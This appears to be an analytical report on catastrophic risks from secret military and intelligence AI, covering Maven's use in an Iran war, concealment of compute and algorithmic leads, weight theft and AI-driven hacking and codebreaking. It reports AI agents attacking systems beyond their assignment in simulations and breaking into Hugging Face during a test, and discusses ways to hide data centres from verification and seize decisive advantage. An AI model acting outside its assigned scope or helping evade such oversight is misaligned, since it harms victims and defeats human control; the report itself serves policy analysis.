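# Catastrophic risk from secret military and intelligence uses of advanced AI

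## What counts as secret military and intelligence AI

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, plan operations, propose targets and support hacking. Governments keep much of this work secret, as they do with other military work, but most of it does not threaten any country's form of government. The worry about catastrophe is limited to a smaller set of possible cases, in which a state has far more capable AI than its rivals, legislature or citizens know about, and uses it to kill on an enormous scale or seize power irreversibly.

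### Terms

The systems that matter most are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, define them as the most advanced "foundation models", which developers train on large datasets and users can apply to many purposes. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) distinguish such systems, which can plan and reason across subjects, from narrow tools such as image recognition. They add that the boundary is blurring. The military systems now in use combine both kinds.

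A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and change it with further training. A customer who only sends questions to the developer's servers can do neither, and the developer can cut off their access.

A classified network is one that a government reserves for secret information and opens only to people it has cleared. The three main levels of secrecy in the United States are confidential, secret and top secret, according to the German broadcaster DW. The US military runs SIPRNet for classified material and JWICS for top-secret material, and neither connects to outside networks, according to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*.

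A secret programme is the development or use of AI by or for a state's military or intelligence services, where the state withholds the programme's existence, abilities or uses from the public. Withholding any one of these is enough, so a programme with a public name and a known budget can still count.

Two further terms describe what such a programme might gain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made "decisive strategic advantage" a standard phrase with his book *Superintelligence* (2014), using it to mean a superiority in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the whole world. This superiority has to hold against every rival, including those with nuclear weapons, so it requires much more than winning a war. An entrenched advantage is power that its holder can keep indefinitely because elections, courts, revolts and foreign pressure no longer work against it. A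 state can have either advantage without the other. For example, a ruler who has automated the police may be impossible to remove from within the country but still lose a war abroad.

An outcome is catastrophic if it involves mass death of the kind a nuclear war would cause, or a lasting loss of self-government, in which people can no longer choose or remove their rulers and have no realistic prospect of regaining that power. A mistaken air strike or an unlawful wiretap is a grave wrong but not catastrophic in this sense. Such cases are still evidence of how armed forces behave with the AI they already have.

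### Three ways a secret programme can arise

A company can train a model, decide against releasing it, and share it with the state. Developers routinely hold models that the public has not seen. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) mentions an OpenAI model that took second place in an international programming final before the company had disclosed which model it was. The public normally gets access when the product goes on sale. If the company instead withholds the model while an intelligence agency uses it, that is a secret programme, even though nobody has built anything new. Governments can also change who may have a model. Harris and Cho note that the US Commerce Department reportedly placed export controls on two models from the developer Anthropic, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 12 June 2026 and lifted them on 30 June. These controls fell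 far short of reserving a model for the government, but they show that a government order can change access to a model within weeks.

Most commonly today, secret military and intelligence AI starts as a commercial model, which the state runs on its classified networks and adapts to its own purposes. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, but the state may want to change those refusals, and whoever sets them decides what counts as misuse. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports, from records obtained through a lawsuit, that the US military wanted a model with "minimal refusal rates". The developer also can no longer see how its model is used. In the spring of 2026, hundreds of Google employees warned their chief executive that harmful uses might occur in classified work without their knowledge, according to *Google,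 Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

A state can also build its own model, but computing power is an obstacle. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, called it one of his department's biggest challenges in September 2026, and said the department cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the department was asking Congress to fund "AI Arsenal", a programme under which the government would own data centres and contractors would run them. A cheaper option is to start with an open model, whose weights anyone may download, and train it further on secret material without the developer's help. Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) identifies two makers of open models, the chip company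 Nvidia and the start-up Reflection, among the Pentagon's new suppliers for classified work.

The routes differ in how much outsiders know. A company that withholds a model knows what the model can do, and may know what the state does with it. A company whose model runs on a classified network knows the original model but little about how it is used. When a state trains its own model, outsiders may know nothing about it. This is one reason to track where secure data centres are being built.

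### Maven and the Iran war

The US military's use of frontier models is the best documented, partly because US officials speak at trade conferences and US reporters can sue for records. Other states may use these models just as much but publish less about it.

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon experiment in using AI to search drone footage, which analysts had been going through frame by frame. Google was the original contractor, but more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter of protest in 2018 and the company let the contract lapse, as Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) recounts. The data company Palantir later became the main contractor. Its Maven Smart System now shows satellite images, sensor data, intelligence on enemy troops and the positions of friendly forces overlaid on one screen. An operator who sees a possible target can start a targeting procedure from that screen. The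 software then assesses which aircraft or missiles are available and gives the commander a set of options. People with no technical training can query all this in ordinary English through a language model, which until 2026 was Anthropic's Claude.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. That is about 340 a day, which agrees with an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think-tank, of 300 to 500 a day once the campaign had settled. Mazol added that Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September. Both officials spoke on the record, but they were also promoting a system the department is buying. Their figures show that Maven was very widely used, but not how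 many of those targets it proposed, how many it got wrong, or what officers would have struck without it. The Pentagon and Palantir both declined to comment during the war on how Maven was performing. Maven therefore meets the definition of a secret programme even though it is widely covered in the press.

Press accounts go further, but their sourcing is weaker. According to News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), two unnamed people told the Washington Post that Maven and Claude together generated hundreds of possible targets before the attack, with coordinates, and ranked them by importance. If this is right, a frontier model helped determine what came to a commander's attention. Just before the war, Annett and Giordano argued in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026) that AI changes command most at this stage, where officers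 respond to a list that software has already filtered and seldom see the raw data behind it.

Officials and unnamed sources also disagree about how long Claude stayed in use after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the undersecretary in charge of research, said in September that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" and that its users now had versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that the department announced it had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether only after a court ruling on 25 September. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* reports that people who had worked with the department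 told the BBC that Claude was in use against Iran until the week before that announcement, and that it was embedded in Maven. Michael had an interest in showing that the switch had gone smoothly, and several of the BBC's sources withheld their names. If outsiders cannot learn which model a well-known system uses, they will learn even less about a system whose existence the state conceals.

In the worst single event of the campaign, on its first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed 123 children, by Bloomberg's count. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* summarises Bloomberg's report on an internal Pentagon inquiry, in which officials faulted some staff for relying too heavily on Maven and expecting it to flag outdated intelligence, which it was not doing. The officials spoke anonymously, according to Zee News' *Did AI and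 preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, and described several lapses: old imagery, too little time, and cuts to the teams that protect civilians, none of whose members had reviewed the site. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. None of this establishes that AI caused the strike.

Speed did not settle the Iran war either. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that nearly nine months in, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". This is one war, and current models are a poor guide to much stronger ones. Still, the state with the most advanced publicly known military AI did not get a conclusive result against an opponent without nuclear weapons, and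 a decisive advantage would require far more than defeating such an opponent.

### Who supplies the classified networks

In May 2026 the Department of Defense, which the administration now also calls the War Department, announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". The companies are SpaceX (which now owns the developer xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover networks at Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7, the tier above it. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) describes Impact Level 6 as the tier for information up to secret. A Pentagon official told the Los Angeles Times that some of the companies had active contracts and others were still waiting for theirs, so an agreement does not mean that a company's system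 is already working on these networks.

Government users can also have worse AI tools than the public. One US official told Vincent that with Claude at home he could do in twenty minutes what took four hours on government systems, where he could not build software agents or connect the model to his email. He was describing GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform, and the classified tools may be better. Still, his experience is a reason to doubt that a state's secret AI must be more advanced than commercial AI.

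### What current models can do

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, at about an hour. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at sixteen hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. One of the BBC's sources said Pentagon staff used Mythos models during the dispute with Anthropic. However, the ability to complete long test tasks does not yet amount to national power. Pruet and colleagues judged in February 2026 that either the models were not capable enough to change the foundations of a nation's power, or nobody had worked out how to use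 them to do so.

### From a lead to lasting power

Amadori and colleagues give the name "dominance doctrine" to the argument that connects present AI systems to world dominance. Its proponents expect AI to eventually do most AI research. Progress would then depend on how good a developer's existing AI was, so the leader would pull further ahead, and a lead of months could become impossible to close. The leader would use its AI to design new weapons and defences, disable its rivals' forces while suffering little harm itself, and shut down every other AI programme. Each step is open to dispute. The argument assumes that operators keep control of their AI, which a second school of experts denies. A third school doubts that AI will yield weapons of this kind at all. Amadori and colleagues also question whether the winning state would stay stable at home.

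For a secret programme to end in lasting domination, a state first needs a lead, meaning the time a follower would need to reach the leader's current abilities. Because the programme is secret, the state must also conceal that lead, or at least its size, for as long as rivals and domestic overseers could still react. It then has to use the lead to gain power over people who would resist, whether foreign armies or, in an AI-enabled coup, its own institutions, and entrench that power before others catch up. Mass death does not require all of these steps, because a rival that suspects a hidden lead, rightly or wrongly, might attack before the leader has used it to gain any power.

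## How an AI lead is kept secret, and for how long

A state that wants to conceal an AI lead has to hide both ideas, which can leak in a short conversation, and computers, which can draw as much electricity as a small city. Outsiders have a fair chance of finding the computers but are much less likely to learn what runs on them. They may therefore know that a rival has a large AI programme without knowing how far ahead it is.

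### What a state can hide

Ideas are the easiest part of an AI lead to hide. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) studies "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems, some of which amount to a few lines of code. These insights also affect how much a state can do with a given number of chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a model of a given ability to about a third every year. On that estimate, a state whose algorithms were secretly one year ahead could do with 100,000 chips what its rivals would need 300,000 for. A rival that knew how many chips the state had, but didn't know about its better algorithms, would therefore underestimate what it could do.

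Further training is almost as easy to hide, because adapting a finished model to secret material usually takes far less computing power than training it from scratch and can be done in an existing building. Developers also improve finished models by giving them tools, better instructions or more time to reason. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an informal estimate by Anthropic that such improvements are equivalent to another threefold gain in efficiency each year.

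Outsiders also struggle to see how an organisation uses a model internally. When a company sells a model, customers report its faults, researchers test it and competitors examine it. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a model kept inside the company produces none of these signals. Companies often give their own staff versions that comply with any request, and may let these models start training runs or change the company's code.

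Kwon and Casper examined four sets of rules from Europe and the United States and found that none lets a regulator independently establish which internal systems exist. California's law requires confidential summaries of risk but not the test data behind them. New York's requires developers to register themselves but not their internal systems. A bill in Congress would let officials demand code and weights, but they would first need to know which company to ask. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers report what their internal models can do and how they use and control them. Such reports would help outsiders judge a company's lead, but they would help less with a government's lead because a government can exempt its own work.

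A state can also keep results secret, such as a new mathematical method or a weapon design, although it risks revealing them whenever it acts on them. Even an observer with good access might misjudge their importance. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AI can't be counted the way planes or missiles can, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. The leading state has the same problem, so it may not know how large its own lead is.

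### What outsiders can see

Researchers usually measure large AI clusters in H100s, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts (MW). Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate 150 MW including the servers and network around the chips, and up to 200 MW for newer, denser hardware. A power station or grid connection of that size is hard to hide. A state could still generate the electricity covertly. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts.

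Satellites can pick out data centres by their cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how this gets harder as sites get smaller. A 10 MW site, with about 10,000 H100s, fits into 2,000 square metres but needs rows of cooling towers or large chillers, which are very unusual on a building that small. A site a tenth of that size can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100s fit inside a 12-metre container. In the one test behind these figures, an automatic classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all those below. But the owners of those sites were not trying to hide them, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public researchers who ran the test.

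Investigators can also trace chips from production to sale, because only a handful of companies can make the most advanced chips and the memory that goes with them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace much of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for, which would still be enough for ten clusters of 100,000. Tracing a chip to its owner also doesn't show where it is, and the large sites that Epoch AI had located held only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal.

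Teague and colleagues tested an extreme hiding place, the seabed. They found power and cooling manageable. The main obstacle was maintenance, because technicians in a large cluster constantly reseat connectors, clean optical parts and replace failed links by hand. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. A state could install plenty of spare equipment instead of making repairs, but this would be expensive and cause long delays.

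The seabed also offers little secrecy during construction. Few shipyards can build the pressure vessels, and perhaps twenty to thirty ships in the world can lay the power cables, all carrying transponders that outsiders can track. A running cluster's heat would probably not show at the surface except in calm, shallow water. But because it would be hard to build one there unnoticed, Teague and colleagues consider underground sites, or sites disguised as ordinary industry, more likely hiding places.

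People also leave traces. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) lists suppliers' records, news reports and social media posts among the ways to find a concealed data centre, and Scher and Thiergart add spies, whistleblowers and accidental leaks. Researchers who disappear from public view can also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing work on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Allies must be working on a bomb. A similar silence would be weaker evidence today, because AI companies already keep much of their research secret for commercial reasons.

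All these methods are meant to find hidden facilities, but a state may not need one. A satellite photograph of a data centre does not show which programs its chips are running. The Pentagon's proposed AI Arsenal sites would have public budgets and visible buildings, but the models trained inside could remain secret. A company could also run a secret project on part of a known site. States could in principle agree to inspect each other's workloads. Without such an agreement, an outsider can estimate only a rough upper limit on a rival's computing power and has to guess at its algorithms.

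### How a hidden lead grows or shrinks

A simple model shows what a lead depends on. Suppose that two states' AI improves at the same rate, r points a year on some scale of ability, and that one state is L years ahead. The gap between them is rL points. Now suppose that the leader uses its hidden AI to speed up its own research, so that it improves at a faster rate, r′. It then gains r′ − r points on the follower each year. After t years:

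gap = rL + (r′ − r)t

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, can be used to measure the lead. In a data insight of September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If a leader is half a year ahead (L = 0.5) and its hidden AI speeds up its progress by half, to 21 points a year (r′ = 21), the gap grows from 7 points to 14 in one year. The follower, still gaining 14 points a year, would then need a full year instead of six months to reach the leader's score at that point.

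| Leader's rate (r′) | Gap at the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 points a year: hidden AI speeds up research | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| 14 points a year: no change | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 10.5 points a year: secrecy slows research | 7 | 3.5 | 0 |

The index does not measure military power, and nobody knows how much a 14-point gap would matter in a war. The values of L and r′ are assumptions chosen to show how the formula works. The formula also assumes that both rates stay constant, but r′ would rise over time if an AI kept improving its own successors.

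MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could fit a century's worth of technological progress into a decade. They estimate that the world's research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total amount of thinking that AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Once AI can replace human researchers and does a comparable amount of work, total research effort would grow at closer to AI's rate. This is a projection from recent trends, and it depends on AI becoming a real substitute for researchers.

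Developers report that AI plays a growing role in their own work. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI wrote about 90 per cent of the company's code. They also cite OpenAI's plan to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full automated researcher by March 2028. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had met the first goal by its own measurements, and that people still set its research priorities.

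However, the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of research speed. Researchers still have to choose experiments and wait for scarce chips to run them, and secrecy doesn't give a programme more chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect smaller gains in fields that need slow or expensive experiments. Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year covers a period in which developers came to rely heavily on AI for coding, so r already includes any help they got from it. Rivals also get such help, some of it from models that anyone can download. The leader widens the gap only if its hidden AI is better at research than the AI its rivals use, and no public evidence shows an advantage large enough to raise the rate from 14 to 21 points a year.

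### How long earlier secrets lasted

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed more than 100,000 people at its height, and most of them did not know what they were making. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, a month before the first test on 16 July. Soviet scientists exploded a close copy on 29 August 1949. The American lead lasted four years, and historians commonly estimate that espionage shortened it by one or two. The Soviet Union spent much of that time finding uranium and building reactors, which stolen documents could not supply. American intelligence analysts also overestimated the lead. In July 1949 they still considered mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

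Mathematical secrets have lasted longer, since the work needs few people and no factories. Public-key cryptography allows two people to communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. James Ellis, at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in 1970 that it was possible, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in the United States in 1976. In 1977, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman worked out essentially the same method as Cocks. GCHQ kept its work secret for 27 years, until 1997, but its lead lasted only about six years for the idea and four for the method, because outsiders made the same discoveries without any leak. GCHQ also seems to have got little practical use from its lead.

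Differential cryptanalysis, which attacks a cipher by tracking how small differences in the input change the output, gave its discoverers a longer lead. Researchers at IBM knew of it by 1974, when they were designing the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard, and they strengthened the design against it. The US National Security Agency (NSA) already knew the technique and wanted it kept secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered it and presented it publicly in 1990, and Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, confirmed the earlier discovery in 1994. The lead lasted about sixteen years, partly because very few people outside governments and IBM were studying cipher design in the 1970s.

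Many people now work on the same problems in AI, so others should rediscover a secret method sooner than they would in a smaller field. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and disclosed little about how it had trained it. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model and its method. But OpenAI's release had shown that the approach worked, which the rivals of a secret programme would not know.

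These cases may also mislead, since historians can study only secrets that eventually came out. They suggest that a state could hide a particular AI algorithm for years, but that a broad lead in AI, which depends on many people and machines, would stay secret for much less time if a rival had good spies.

### Theft

Theft can end an AI lead far more abruptly than it ended the American lead in nuclear weapons. Even with Fuchs's information, the Soviet Union still had years of industrial work to do. Someone who copies a model's weights can run the model as soon as they have enough suitable computers, which a major state already owns. In the example above, a rival that stole the weights after one year would close the 14-point gap. It could then use the same AI to speed up its own research, which would also remove the difference between r′ and r. A thief with few chips would gain less, because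 it could run fewer copies and fewer experiments. Because copying leaves the original in place, the leader might not notice the theft and might keep planning around a lead it no longer had.

The usual measure of protection against such theft comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The report defines five security levels by the kind of attacker a developer could probably stop.

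| Security level | Attackers the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers who make opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Organised cybercrime groups and disloyal insiders |
| 4 | The most capable states, in their ordinary operations |
| 5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority |

A model that might decide the balance of power would be a top priority for every major intelligence service, so the relevant standard is security level 5 (SL5). *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, first released in 2026, describes attackers at this level as having techniques years ahead of anything publicly known.

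Leading developers appear to be well short of that. In 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. According to Daily Sabah, the report relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not confirm it. RAND had not published any such rating. Some on-the-record statements support the report, however. Gupta, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, as saying that neither had fully reached level 3. Gupta also notes that Anthropic admitted in an August risk report that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders and state hackers using advanced methods, and said it did not believe any leading developer had reached the necessary standard.

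The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that developers sometimes still kept model weights on researchers' own computers, including laptops, although he expected them to confine weights to data centres in future. Algorithmic insights are harder to lock away than weights because they are scattered through code, documents, messages and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways in which an attacker could get at them. Their main remedy is to divide the work so that few people know a complete insight. To keep insights from the most capable states, a developer might also need isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on travel and remote work, some of which would require government help and years of preparation.

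Such measures would slow research. Rosen told the Financial Times that isolating systems and restricting employees' access could delay the improvement of models, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the highest levels of protection to restrict ordinary research substantially. This slowdown lowers r′ in the formula. If secrecy cut the leader's progress by a quarter, to 10.5 points a year, a six-month lead would disappear within two years without any theft. A leader with weak security may move faster but lose its whole lead at once to theft. A hidden lead grows only if AI speeds up the leader's research more than security slows it.

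Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any AI advantage short-lived. The security record so far supports that view for leads held by today's companies, at least when the rival is a state with plenty of chips. It is weaker evidence about models on classified networks, because their protections are secret. But the developer usually holds a copy of the original model, so a rival may be able to steal most of what it wants without breaking into a classified network.

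### Proposals for a state-run project

One response is to bring the work under government control. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Rendall and colleagues write that the recommendation came amid growing talk of a race with China. The commission made its proposal in a public report and wanted Congress to fund the effort through contracts with leading AI and data-centre companies, although the comparison to the Manhattan Project suggests secrecy.

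The United States has no publicly known programme of that kind. The closest is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 with an order that also invoked the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy runs it, and its stated purpose is to speed up scientific research using the national laboratories' computers and data. The Mission is hardly secret, since Accenture Federal Services, a contractor, sponsored an episode of the podcast ChinaTalk in which one of the company's managing directors discussed its work on the Mission. For its military networks, the government has so far preferred to buy access to commercial models, as in its agreements with eight companies in May 2026.

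A state-run project could vet its staff more strictly than a company does and put its computers on guarded sites. Governments could also give private developers much of that protection without taking them over. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to bring American AI systems up to RAND's highest security level. Rosen wants the government to share classified threat assessments and security expertise with the companies.

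A single national project would also have drawbacks for secrecy. Hundreds of well-known researchers would change employers at about the same time, and foreign intelligence services would know where to concentrate their efforts. Klaus Fuchs had passed British security checks and was working at a guarded army site when he gave the Soviet Union information about the atomic bomb's design.

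## Secret hacking and codebreaking

A state with a hidden AI lead gains power over others only when it uses that lead. Hacking and codebreaking are likely early uses because they need little besides computers and the victim may never notice. A state that could enter its rivals' networks at will could read their war plans, copy the weights of their best models or switch off equipment they depend on, possibly including parts of their nuclear command systems. Gaining that kind of access takes several steps, and public tests cover some of them much better than others.

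### From computing power to intelligence

An attack usually starts with a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. A vulnerability is called a zero-day if the maker does not yet know about it. The attacker builds an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, and uses it to enter the target's network. To read the target's files or disable its equipment, the attacker must then reach the machines that store or control them and escape notice there, for years if the purpose is espionage.

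Computing power helps most with finding flaws and building exploits, because a computer can check the results. An exploit either works on a copy of the software or fails, so an AI can try thousands of ideas without a person judging each one. All this happens on the attacker's own machines, where a failure costs only computing time. Inside a real network, a failure may alert the defenders. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, exposes the attacker with probability d, and otherwise changes nothing. The chance that an attacker who keeps trying will succeed before the defenders notice is:

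p / (p + d)

If each attempt has a 30% chance of succeeding and nobody is watching, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually get in. If each attempt also has a 30% chance of being detected and stopped for good, the attacker's overall chance of getting in is one half. Extra computing power doesn't improve that chance unless it makes each attempt more likely to succeed or less likely to be detected.

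The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, and estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had captured the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos had also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system. Neither simulation had active defenders, so the results show how well the models can enter a network and move through it, but give little evidence of whether they could stay hidden.

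On 28 September, AISI reported another kind of problem. It had tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, again in simulation, with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment through a software supplier, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that did this in a secret operation could expose the operation, because the defenders of each extra system it entered might detect it.

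In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to try to hack into about thirty organisations, some of them government agencies. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and said the group got into a small number of its targets. Anthropic discovered the campaign because it could see how the group was using Claude. A state that ran a model on its own computers could not be detected this way.

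The victim of a secret attack may still notice it. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that about 700 agents had taken part. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. The evidence involving US agencies is weaker. The Associated Press (AP) reported in September that OpenAI agents had probed US government websites during the summer, but probing a website doesn't amount to breaking into it.

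### The Mythos test on classified systems

In 2026 US intelligence agencies tested Anthropic's Mythos model on their own classified networks. They worked with Anthropic through Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to the model. The test became public on 11 June, when Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate hearing that Mythos had got into nearly all of the government's classified systems, "not in weeks but in hours". Warner said his source was General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and US Cyber Command.

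On 23 June an unnamed US official gave the AP a narrower account, reported in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official said that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. Warner and the official agree that the model found flaws quickly, but only Warner said it got into the systems. Neither account is strong evidence, because Warner was repeating what someone had told him and the official was anonymous.

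The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) stresses that the agencies were examining their own defences and that nobody has claimed an outside breach. The main classified networks don't connect to the internet, so a foreign attacker would first need some way in, such as a disloyal employee or an infected device. Agencies testing their own networks may have skipped that step.

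The test also doesn't show how far ahead Mythos was. More than 100 security experts and executives wrote to the government in June that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". They wanted the government to lift its restrictions on Anthropic's models, so they had a reason to understate how unusual the models were. If they were right, a state that kept such a model to itself would gain only a small lead in hacking.

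### How encryption protects messages

Hackers often get around encryption by stealing a message before the sender encrypts it or after the recipient decrypts it. Codebreakers attack the encryption itself, and can do so using recorded traffic, without accessing the target's network.

Most secure communication on the internet begins with public-key cryptography. Each user has a public key, which anyone may see, and a matching private key. The two are linked by a calculation that is easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. In RSA, for example, multiplying two large prime numbers is quick, but recovering them from the product takes too long to be practical. Elliptic-curve cryptography uses a calculation on the points of a curve and gives similar protection with shorter keys. With the best general methods known until recently, working out a private key on P-256, a widely used curve, would take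 about 2^128 operations.

Public-key cryptography also produces digital signatures, which prove that a website or software update comes from the right source. A codebreaker who recovered a private signing key could impersonate a bank, or hack into computers by passing off malicious software as a genuine update.

In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Nobody has built one that large. Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but relies on math problems that researchers believe even a quantum computer could not solve in a reasonable time. Two of the main US standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

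Users can't wait until someone breaks the old methods, because spies can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as a simple inequality. If information has to stay secret for x years, replacing the encryption will take y years, and the old encryption will hold for z years, some secrets will come out too early whenever:

x + y > z

Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that in June 2026 President Trump ordered US agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum key exchange by 2030 and post-quantum signatures by 2031. Agencies could still send a diplomatic message under the old encryption in 2030, and if the message must stay secret for ten years, that encryption would have to hold until 2040.

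### The cryptography disclosures of late 2026

AI has already broken one serious candidate for post-quantum cryptography. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) describes how Mythos Preview, working largely on its own for about 60 hours, found a hidden symmetry in HAWK, a signature scheme that experts had been reviewing for two years. For the smallest test version, this reduced the work needed to recover a key from about 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. The computing time cost around $100,000. HAWK's designers confirmed the result, which Anthropic announced in July 2026, and withdrew the scheme. No real systems depended on HAWK, but a state could have bought the same research for less than many weapons cost.

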